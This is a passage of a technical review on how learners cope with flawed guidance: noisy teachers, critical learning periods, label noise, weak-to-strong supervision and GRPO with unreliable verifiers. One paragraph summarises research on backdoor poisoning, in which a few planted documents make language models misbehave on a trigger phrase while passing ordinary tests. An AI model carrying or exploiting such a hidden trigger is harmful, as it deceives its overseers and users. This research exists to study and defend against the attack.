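Researchers often simulate a weak teacher by making a good one err at random. Centa and Preux argue in *Soft Action Priors* that real teachers more often have gaps, situations in which they are always wrong. They compared both kinds of teacher, using policies that assign a probability to each action. In the simplest method they tested, the learner receives an added reward equal to the logarithm of the teacher's probability for the action it takes. This reward is about −0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and −4.6 when it is 0.01. Like the penalty in DQfD, it discourages the learner from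 disagreeing with the teacher throughout training.

Their own version multiplies the added reward by a weight between 0 and 1 that the learner adjusts separately for each situation. CLUE had no such weight. The weight rises where the teacher's feedback helps explain the gap between the learner's value estimates and the rewards it receives, and falls where the feedback doesn't.

Centa and Preux ran the comparison in a thousand randomly generated 20 by 20 grids with walls. They first made the teachers deliberately give bad guidance on a random 15%, 30% or 50% of steps, and the adjustable versions clearly outperformed the standard ones. They then made teachers that were always wrong in three, five or ten cells, mostly near the best path.

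Three bad cells were enough to make the standard methods worse than learning with no teacher. A trained learner's path was only about ten steps long, so a few wrong cells could block much of it. The teacher was also wrong on every visit to a bad cell, so the learner never received good advice there to offset the bad. With three bad cells, the adjustable versions still did better than unadvised learners, and with five and ten they did much better than the standard methods.

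The learned weights differed less between bad cells and other cells than these results might suggest. They averaged about 0.30 in bad cells and 0.43 elsewhere, partly because every weight started near 0.5 and changed little in cells the learner seldom visited.

In five harder tasks with simulated walking robots, the teachers were the best policies from earlier training, with no deliberate errors added. A standard method quickly learned to imitate them but tended to get worse as training continued, and it made no progress in two of the tasks. The adjustable version beat the unadvised learner in four of the five tasks. Centa and Preux tried four settings for how fast the weights change, and the best setting differed between tasks, so a designer would still need to tune it.

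*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) used potential-based shaping so that a flawed demonstration could not change the best policy. The learner receives a single recording of the positions a demonstrator passed through, without the actions. The potential at each step is minus the distance to the next recorded position. The learner also relabels its past moves as if the positions it reached had been its targets, so it can learn from attempts that missed the recorded route.

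The researchers tested D-Shape on grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells, where the learner lost 1 point for every step until it reached the goal. Some demonstrations ended at the wrong cell, up to 6 steps from the goal in the two smaller grids and up to 12 in the largest. D-Shape's average return over 30 runs was the best possible in every case.

Wang and colleagues also tested an ordinary penalty for distance from the demonstrated position. With a well-chosen weight, this learner also reached the best return, though more slowly. When the weight was too large, its performance moved away from the optimum during training because the penalty had changed which policy was best. The weight doesn't affect which policy is best under D-Shape, but the evidence comes from small grids with no obstacles.

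### Mixed-quality data since 2025

Many recent robot systems begin by copying large collections of human demonstrations, so developers often have to decide what to do with the poor ones. One approach is to remove them. *CUPID* (2025) runs a trained robot policy, records where it succeeds and fails, estimates how much each demonstration contributed to those results, and removes the demonstrations that hurt performance. On the robomimic benchmark, policies trained on less than a third of the data selected in this way could match the best known results.

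Such filtering needs information about success, which plain copying does not use. It also differs from grading the operators, because a skilled operator can make a recording that harms the policy, and a weak one can supply the only example of recovering from a mistake.

The other approach keeps the poor data and labels it. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A network learns to predict, at each moment of an attempt, how well the attempt will turn out. The program then labels every recorded action as better or worse than expected, and the robot's policy trains on all the actions with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, that input is always set to "better". The robot can therefore learn to recognize bad actions without adopting them, provided the predictions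 are accurate enough to label them correctly.

The company reports that RECAP more than doubled the rate at which its robots completed some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved their failures. Those gains came from practice and corrections as well as better use of the original demonstrations, so they don't show how much the marking alone contributed.

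## Experiments on whether harm lasts after the bad guidance stops

Several of the methods described so far eventually stop the learner from following bad advice, either by fading the advice out or by dropping it once the learner's own estimates look better. The guidance is sound from then on, but the learner's earlier training still affects it, so it may not catch up with a learner that never had bad advice.

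When Q-learning stores its values in a table, old errors fade with further updates. Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the previous estimate, where α is the learning rate, so after n updates the original estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.3, less than a thousandth of the original estimate remains after 20 updates. The proofs about added rewards depend on old estimates fading in this way.

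A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, each of which affects many answers. Many settings of the weights can fit the same training examples perfectly, but some do much better than others on new examples. The setting that training reaches can depend on the starting weights.

Researchers test whether the harm lasts by training a network on flawed material, then on good material until its accuracy levels off. They compare it with a network trained only on good material.

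### Blurred images first, sharp images later

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, modelled their experiment on childhood cataracts, which can permanently impair vision if surgery comes too late. They trained networks to sort the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images 32 pixels wide, into ten categories. The networks first trained on images blurred by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again. After a set number of epochs (passes through the training images), they switched to the sharp versions for another 160 epochs. Every network therefore had the same amount of training on sharp images, and only the amount of blurred training before it varied.

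When the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network's error levelled off at up to three times the usual level. A 40-epoch blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, while the network was still improving fast, and had little or no effect later in training.

Achille and colleagues found a similar loss when they kept the learning rate fixed, so the loss does not depend on a falling rate. The rate had otherwise fallen by 3% per epoch, to about 16% of its starting value by epoch 60, which could have slowed recovery because the network changes less at each step. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the main experiment and found the same pattern, with accuracies about one percentage point below the originals. Achille and colleagues and *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) both report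 that the lasting loss grows with the number of layers.

Networks that began with upside-down images or swapped labels, where every cat might be called a truck, soon recovered with no lasting harm. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting damage, but less than blur, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur is worse because it teaches the network, falsely, that images have no fine detail.

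### Wrong labels, later corrected

*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested bad guidance more directly. The researchers gave a network incorrect labels for some CIFAR-10 images during the first 1,000 epochs, then switched to the full set with correct labels. In one version, they drew new incorrect labels at the start of each epoch. The network eventually fit its training images about as well as usual, but its accuracy on new images levelled off significantly lower.

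*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes a harsher test, in which four types of network first memorised completely random labels. The networks then trained on the true labels and learned those perfectly too, but did poorly on new images. However, they reached good accuracy if the second phase included regularisation (a penalty on large weights) or randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images.

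Only the random labels did lasting harm, although swapped labels can be just as wrong. This is probably because swapped labels still depend on what the picture shows. A network can learn to recognise cats while calling them trucks, and afterwards it only has to change the name. With random labels, it can only memorise individual images.

Adding errors to the labels can even help a network recover from earlier bad training. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested a network that had memorised random labels and then learned the true ones. It classified only 48% of new images correctly, and ordinary training could not improve it because it had no mistakes left to correct on the training images. When the researchers added random noise to the labels, the weights kept changing, and accuracy came within 1% of a normally trained network's.

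Regularisation does not always prevent lasting harm, though. Achille and colleagues trained their main network with weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, and the blur still did lasting damage.

### Correct data can leave a lasting loss too

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found a similar loss even though all their images were sharp and correctly labelled. They trained networks on a random half of the images until learning levelled off, then on all of them. The table gives accuracy on new images, in per cent, for one of the two training methods they used.

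| Learner and images | All images from the start | Half first, then all |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Deep network, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| Deep network, house numbers | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8 | 33.3 |

Logistic regression lost little accuracy because its training problem has no separate local minima, so the starting point hardly matters. For deep networks, even a few epochs on half the images lowered final accuracy. Ash and Adams found training settings that closed the gap, but those networks took about as long to train as new ones and retained little from the first phase.

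The harm can be greater in reinforcement learning, because the learner collects its own data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a simulated four-legged robot gather 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. The robot then trained normally, but it had still not recovered after nearly a million new steps. The problem was heavy overuse of a few early experiences, which were themselves accurate.

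In a second experiment, they trained an agent nine times per step, which was enough to make it fail. They then gave its stored experiences to a new agent, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the failing agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

These two studies, which don't test bad guidance, suggest that some of the loss after blurred images or wrong labels may come from any narrow early training. In the 2025 replication, starting with only 1,000 images caused a noticeably larger loss than starting with blurred ones. To isolate the effect of wrong guidance, an experimenter would need a comparison network whose early training was equally long and narrow but correct.

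### How a network might lose its ability to adapt

The usual name for this problem is loss of plasticity, a reduced ability to learn new things. Achille and colleagues looked for its cause with a measure called Fisher information. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the network's output probabilities change by about

δ · Fδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Large entries in F belong to weights that the network relies on heavily. The total rose quickly early in training and fell once accuracy began to level off, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed almost the same curve.

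By the same measure, a network trained on sharp images relied mainly on its middle layers, which process details of intermediate size. After 100 epochs of blur, the network relied on its top layers instead, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped when training switched to sharp images. If the blur ended earlier, the layers could partly reorganise. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that the shift between layers caused the loss of performance.

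Ash and Adams point to a difference in the size of the corrections. A network that has already learned half the images makes almost no errors on them, so the new images produce much larger corrections than the old ones. In a network that starts fresh, both halves produce corrections of similar size.

"Loss of plasticity" can refer to two different failures. The image networks could still learn the new data perfectly, but they generalised worse from it. The robot failed to improve even on its own task. A designer who watches only training accuracy would notice the robot's kind of failure but miss the image networks' kind.

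### Resetting, shrinking and perturbing

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reset the last few layers of the network to random values at regular intervals and keep all the stored experience. For small networks, they reset every layer. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, because the network can relearn from the stored data. Deleting that data as well was highly damaging.

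On 26 Atari games, resets raised one method's average score over the middle half of the results from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated movement tasks, they raised the scores of two other methods from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. Resets helped most when the agent trained many times on each experience. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled one method's score.

A reset removes what the network has learned, but not errors in the stored data. If the stored moves include an advisor's false rewards, the new layers will learn them again, so a designer would first have to remove or correct those rewards.

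Ash and Adams propose a gentler method, shrink and perturb. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes it as

new weights = λ × old weights + γ × fresh random weights

where λ and γ lie between 0 and 1. Shrinking makes a network less confident without necessarily changing its answers. Suppose a simple three-layer network prefers one of two categories by a score difference of 10, which makes it 99.995% confident. With a λ of 0.6, the difference shrinks by a factor of 0.6³, to 2.16, and confidence drops to about 90%. The network still gives the same answer, but familiar examples now produce corrections large enough to compete with those from new ones.

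When Ash and Adams supplied images in batches of 1,000, a λ of 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch after every batch and took much less time. They tested the method only on correctly labelled images, so its effect on a misled network is less certain.

### Junk text and the attempt to undo it

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* whether low-quality text does lasting harm to language models that had already completed their main training. They used posts from Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways. By the first definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had over 100 tokens and none of these reactions. By the second, another language model classified posts as junk if they were, for example, sensational or misleading.

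Four models trained on about 1.2 million tokens of either kind, then briefly on examples of following instructions. The effects were strongest for the first definition and for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores on science questions that required step-by-step reasoning, on finding information in long texts, and on compliance with harmful requests. The C4 column shows the effect of the same amount of ordinary, cleaned web text. The last column is derived from the gaps that Xing and colleagues report between the original model and the best repaired ones.

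| Test | Original | C4 | Long, unpopular posts | Random posts | Junk | Junk, then best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 | about 60 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 | about 85 |
| Harmful compliance (lower is better) | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 | about 79 |

To repair the damage, Xing and colleagues tried training on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, and separately on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 web text. The instruction examples helped more. At best, the repair recovered about three-fifths of the loss on long texts, but only about a seventh of the loss in reasoning.

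Training on C4 alone lowered the model's reasoning score by 10.6 points, about half as much as training on junk did, so some of the loss came from further training itself rather than from the junk. The original model is therefore a demanding standard for judging the repair, and an undamaged model given the same repair training would be a fairer one.

Most of the wrong answers after junk training contained no reasoning, which could mean that the model had learned to give short answers but could still reason. Xing and colleagues tested this by asking the model to revise its answers. When it criticised its own answers, it made more errors. After six rounds of criticism from a stronger model, it skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. But the stronger model also corrected facts and logic, so the result doesn't show how much skill remained.

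The other three models lost less than Llama. On the same reasoning test, the gap between training on junk and training on the longer posts was 14.9 points for Llama but 3.9 for Qwen3 4B, the least sensitive of the four. The repair results come from Llama after training on nothing but junk, so they are close to a worst case. Xing and colleagues call their work a pilot study and limit its conclusions to Twitter/X posts and the models they tested.

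### Toxic text that made later correction easier

Some bad text may even be useful if a model is trained on it early and in moderation. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on C4 plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% of the text, while the amount of clean text stayed the same. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one of their two tests.

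| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering pushes the network's internal activity away from patterns associated with toxic text while the network is in use. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so steering it away from toxicity disturbs those ideas too. Training on more toxic examples, in their view, gives toxicity a more distinct pattern. In support of this, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity recognised toxic text slightly more accurately in a model trained with 4chan posts than in one trained without them.

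Steering worked best at about 10%. With larger shares, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Strong steering also made the 10% model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had little effect on this.

The two language-model studies are compatible because they tested different amounts of bad text and different kinds of harm. Li and colleagues mixed a little toxic text into a long run of clean text, whereas Xing and colleagues got their worst results when the final phase of training was all junk. When only 20% of that phase was junk, Llama scored 71.2 in reasoning, close to the 72.1 it scored with no junk. The repair after junk training also had to restore a skill, whereas steering only has to suppress a tendency, which returns when the steering stops.

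The amounts of clean text also differ. Even the smallest training run by Li and colleagues used 20.1 billion tokens, more than 8,000 times the most C4 text that Xing and colleagues tried as a repair. The results from Xing and colleagues show that the harm from junk outlasts a brief repair, but a much longer repair might still remove it, in which case the apparent plateau would be only a delay.

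## Experiments with wrong labels and weaker supervisors

A learner trained only on labels has no separate reward to check them against. Whether it still learns the right answer depends largely on how the wrong labels are distributed.

### Why random mistakes cancel

Suppose a set of photographs has ten classes, and someone replaces 60% of the labels with a class picked at random. A tenth of the replacements are correct, so 46% of the cat pictures are labeled "cat", and each of the other nine labels appears on 6% of them. A network that learns the most common label for these pictures will learn "cat", even though most of their labels are wrong.

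Now suppose the same 60% of cat pictures are all labeled "dog". Among the cat pictures, "dog" labels outnumber "cat" labels 60 to 40, so the network learns to call cats dogs. More photographs can't help, because they have the same split of labels.

In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, with unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if wrong labels are spread evenly across the other classes and their share stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. This threshold is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two, the point at which the right label is no more common than any other.

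With enough data, a network can learn well even when the correct label is only slightly more common than each wrong one. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. For handwritten digits at the highest noise level, every 101 labels include an average of 11 for the correct digit and 10 for each wrong one. Chance can easily reverse a lead of one label, but in 10,100 labels the lead is about 100, roughly twice its typical chance variation of 46, and it grows faster than that variation as data are added. The best network classified 91% of new digits correctly at this noise level. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with ten random labels for each correct one, the best network reached 85%.

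Training with more random labels requires a much larger training set. With 10 random labels per correct one, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits, and with 50 it needed about 10,000. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000. Given enough data, the networks reached similar accuracy at every noise level, so random mistakes cause a plateau only if the designer can't get more data.

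Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels that favoured particular digits. Accuracy was about the same as with evenly spread mistakes until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. They used the best of four learning rates at each noise level. Training on noisier labels generally required lower rates, so a designer who kept the usual rate might see worse results.

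A small share of bad data can still do harm if no good data contradict it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on some documents written to make them misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. About the same number of these documents sufficed for every model size they tried, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Clean text hardly ever contains the phrase, which is probably why more of it didn't prevent the harm. By contrast, the junk posts that Xing and colleagues tested did more damage as their share rose. Without the phrase, the poisoned models behaved normally, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the problem. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect of the poisoning.

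### From the common pattern to the mistakes

When the number of images is fixed, every wrong label replaces a right one, and a large network can eventually memorize the mistakes. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on completely random labels. Several networks fitted essentially every label in the CIFAR-10 training set, but their accuracy on new images stayed at about 10%, the same as guessing. When only some of the labels were random, the networks again fitted all the labels, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the random share rose.

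Comparing two simple programs shows why memorizing noisy labels hurts accuracy. In the example with 60% random replacements, a program that gave each new picture the label of the most similar training picture would be right only 46% of the time, even if it always found a picture of the same class. Under the same assumption, a program that took the most common label among the 50 most similar pictures would find about 23 right labels and about 3 for each other class, so it would almost never be wrong. As networks train on noisy labels, they tend to shift from behaving like the second program to behaving more like the first.

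Later researchers usually credit *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) with the finding that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize exceptions. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured when this change happened in simple networks, with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted at random. After five passes through the data, the networks gave the correct class for 83% to 96% of the mislabelled training examples and had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels. Accuracy on new examples peaked between the third and sixth pass. Memorization began around the tenth pass, and by the 200th the networks reproduced at least 96% of the wrong labels. Measuring accuracy only at the end of training would therefore overestimate the unavoidable harm from the wrong labels.

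The order can also be reversed. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers quickly memorized the whole training set, learning the wrong answers faster than the right ones. Their accuracy on new problems improved substantially only later. If training had stopped at the first sign of memorization, the networks would have seemed unable to learn the task.

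### Stopping early, correcting the loss and dropping examples

Early stopping means ending training before the network memorizes the mistakes. The designer sets some examples aside, measures accuracy on them after every pass and keeps the network from the best one. The set-aside labels can contain random mistakes too. With 60% random replacements, a network whose true accuracy is a will agree with this share of them:

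0.46a + 0.06(1 − a) = 0.06 + 0.40a

The share rises and falls with a, so the best pass is the same by either measure if the set is large enough. The check fails when the wrong labels all point to one look-alike class, because a network that makes the same mistake gets a higher score.

Loss correction accounts for wrong labels by using a table, supplied by the designer, of the probability that each true class receives each label. The network predicts the true class, the program uses the table to convert that prediction into label probabilities, and training compares those with the labels in the data. Suppose 60% of cats have the label "dog" but no dog has the label "cat". If the network is certain a picture shows a cat, the converted prediction is 40% "cat" and 60% "dog". This matches how cats are labeled in the data, so training does not change the network's answer.

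This works even in the case where more data couldn't help, but only if the table is right. To fill it in, someone usually has to check a sample of the labels by hand. A single table also can't describe mistakes that depend on the individual picture, such as when a labeller mistakes cats for dogs only in blurry pictures.

Dropping high-loss examples relies on the period before memorization. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives its label. A cat picture labeled "truck" has a loss of 3.9 if the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.02, while a correct label with a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.2. Early in training, a large loss therefore often indicates a wrong label. But unusual pictures with correct labels also have large losses, and dropping them removes examples the network could have learned a lot from. And if the wrong labels follow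 a pattern the network has already learned, their losses are small and the examples stay in the training set.

### A weak teacher for a strong student

All three defences have trouble with labels from another model, whose mistakes follow from what that model fails to understand. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, used such labels to imitate a problem they expect in the future, when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The procedure was:

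1. Train a small language model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find its ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A student that is no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as it would with correct labels scores 1. In a test with photographs, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, or about 42%. A less capable student recovered 58% but reached an accuracy of only 60.7%, so a higher score doesn't mean a better model. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024)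 points out that the measure also fails when the teacher is more accurate than the student trained on correct labels.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest model's original training used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest's. The table gives the results for two-choice questions about language, for chess puzzles, and for reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

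| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the teacher's labels | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence term, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% for some pairs of similar size | Intermediate models: the teacher labels for a slightly larger model, which labels for the next |
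| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, without ratings, which added about 10 to 20 points |

Students almost always did better than their teachers. For a given teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap in language but less of it in chess. Some chess students with very weak teachers outperformed those teachers but did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles, so the teachers' labels had reduced skill the students already had.

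The confidence term gives the student's own opinion some weight. Instead of the teacher's label alone, the student trains towards

(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

with its own answer rounded to 0 or 1. Over the first fifth of training, α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others, so the student begins by learning the task from the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true, but the student judges it true. With an α of 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and training strengthens the student's disagreement. This helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. For smaller students, the term made results slightly worse.

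### When the student copies the mistakes

Burns and colleagues attribute the students' success to what they had already learned. A large language model can already tell a favourable review from a hostile one, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. The teacher's mistakes may follow patterns that are hard for the student to learn. Consistent with this, larger students shared fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them.

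The students still copied some of their teachers' mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%. In all three tasks, agreement was often clearly higher than the teacher's accuracy. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen any example twice. The student was therefore learning the teacher's mistakes as a general pattern, not memorizing single labels. More data makes this worse because it helps the student match its teacher more closely, and a student that matched perfectly would be no more accurate than the teacher.

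Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by varying it while keeping the accuracy of the labels the same. For one set of science questions, they built teachers that used only some of the student's internal features. The student could reproduce all of these teachers' mistakes, and it was hardly more accurate than they were. When the mistakes were random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. Burns and colleagues also added the teacher's verdict to the text of every question, which made copying trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence term. They warn that their results may be too optimistic, because future models may predict human judgements very well.

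The standard defences did little against a weak teacher's labels. On language tasks, stopping training when the model best matched the teacher's labels recovered about 5 more points of the gap than training to the end. The gain was 15 points when the stopping point was chosen using the correct labels, which a designer wouldn't have. Keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the teacher's accuracy was near 60%, but not when it was 70% to 80%. A loss function that resists random label errors didn't help.

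However, the wrong labels did not ruin the student's internal features. On a subset of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's features was right 72% of the time. After the model had trained on the teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for full training on correct labels. Much of the loss therefore came from how the student turned its features into answers, which correct labels could still repair.

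Theorists have tried to work out when a student will beat its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) states the result of one approach, which Charikar and colleagues introduced in 2024, as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is the distance between the student's answers and the teacher's labels after training, and ε is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.12 and ε 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. Disagreement could also come from the student's own mistakes, so the proofs need further assumptions, often that the student can represent the correct answers exactly. Roughly, the student then learns the closest match to the labels that it can represent, and the part it cannot match consists of the teacher's mistakes.

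*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that a teacher's mistakes affect a student's performance only if the student can express them through its main internal features. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other explanations rely on regularising the student more heavily or stopping its training early. The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) show that the teacher still matters. It has to do well on new examples, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

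### Replications and failures

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the language experiments with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Training with the confidence term did better than plain training on 16 of them, but the difference could be due to chance. Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at these sizes. EleutherAI then trained a classifier on the student's features and removed the 10% of examples where the classifier disagreed most with the teacher. This gave worse results than plain training.

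The size of the gap between teacher and student seems to matter beyond chess. A 7-billion-parameter student trained with the method in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gained much more from a teacher of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters.

Teachers with a consistent bias remain a problem. A medical model might learn to recognize the scanner that one hospital uses for its sickest patients instead of the disease, and a student trained on its labels could learn the same error. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses such cases mathematically, finds that the student can fail to improve on its teacher, and proposes a remedy. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confident but wrong labels can completely destabilize the student's learning when the examples differ from those the teacher trained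 on.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 report from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents. The researchers chose a version of reward modelling, the task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst, and used small open models as teacher and student. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days.

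One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, resembles loss correction but estimates the teacher's error rate separately for each example. It then combines the teacher's label with the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being the better one, but the teacher prefers B. If, on examples of this kind, the teacher picks B 45% of the time when A is better and 60% of the time when B is better, the probability that A is better is

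0.7 × 0.45 / (0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.60) = 0.64

so the student trains towards A despite the label.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score against the correct labels, which a designer with only a weak teacher could not do. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions. Another method relied heavily on the student's initial guesses and failed on programming, where those guesses were poor. Wen and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that had recovered 78%, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance, because the model's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that they asked for those preferences too simply, by having the model choose between A and B without reasoning first.

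## Language models trained on randomly wrong rewards

Burns and colleagues trained their student models on a fixed set of labels. In RLVR, a language model writes its own answers and a verifier marks each one right or wrong, so a faulty verifier can strengthen mistakes the model already makes. But if the verifier does better than chance, its random errors may slow training without worsening final performance. This claim rests on a mathematical argument, and experiments support only part of it.

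### How group-relative training works

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which spread widely after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a 1 if it looks right and a 0 if it looks wrong.
3. The program compares each verdict with the rest of the group: score = (verdict − group mean) / group standard deviation.
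4. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted answers score +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Youden's J combines the two error rates:

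J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J equals the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

### An equation for the share of wrong answers

Rad and colleagues calculated how fast GRPO removes wrong answers when the verdicts are unreliable. They track p, the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. In the simplest version, the model can give only one right answer and one wrong one, and training changes a single number z inside the model, which determines p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

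The verifier's acceptance rate is higher for right answers than for wrong ones by J. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, the verifier accepts a share q = (1 − false negative rate) − Jp of all answers, and its verdicts have a standard deviation of σ = √(q(1 − q)). Because GRPO divides by σ, the average score of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong answer by J/σ.

Each answer then moves z by its score times the effect of z on the logarithm of that answer's probability. The effect is 1 − p for the wrong answer and −p for the right one. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the average push on z is

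p(1 − p) × wrong answer's score − (1 − p)p × right answer's score = −p(1 − p) J/σ

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. With a learning rate of η, the result is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning:

- If J is above 0, p falls towards zero and the model ends up answering correctly.
- If J is 0, p has no tendency to move either way.
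- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

The size of J affects only how fast the model learns. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers, and its false positive rate rises from 30% to 55%, so J falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Late in training nearly all answers are right, so σ depends only on the false negatives and equals √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The share of wrong answers is then roughly σ/(ηJt), so reducing it to 5% takes twice as long with the worse verifier, 32/η instead of 16/η.

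A verifier with a 60% false positive rate and a 50% false negative rate has a J of −0.1. It rejects 40% of wrong answers but 50% of correct ones, so training makes the model less accurate.

### What the equation assumes

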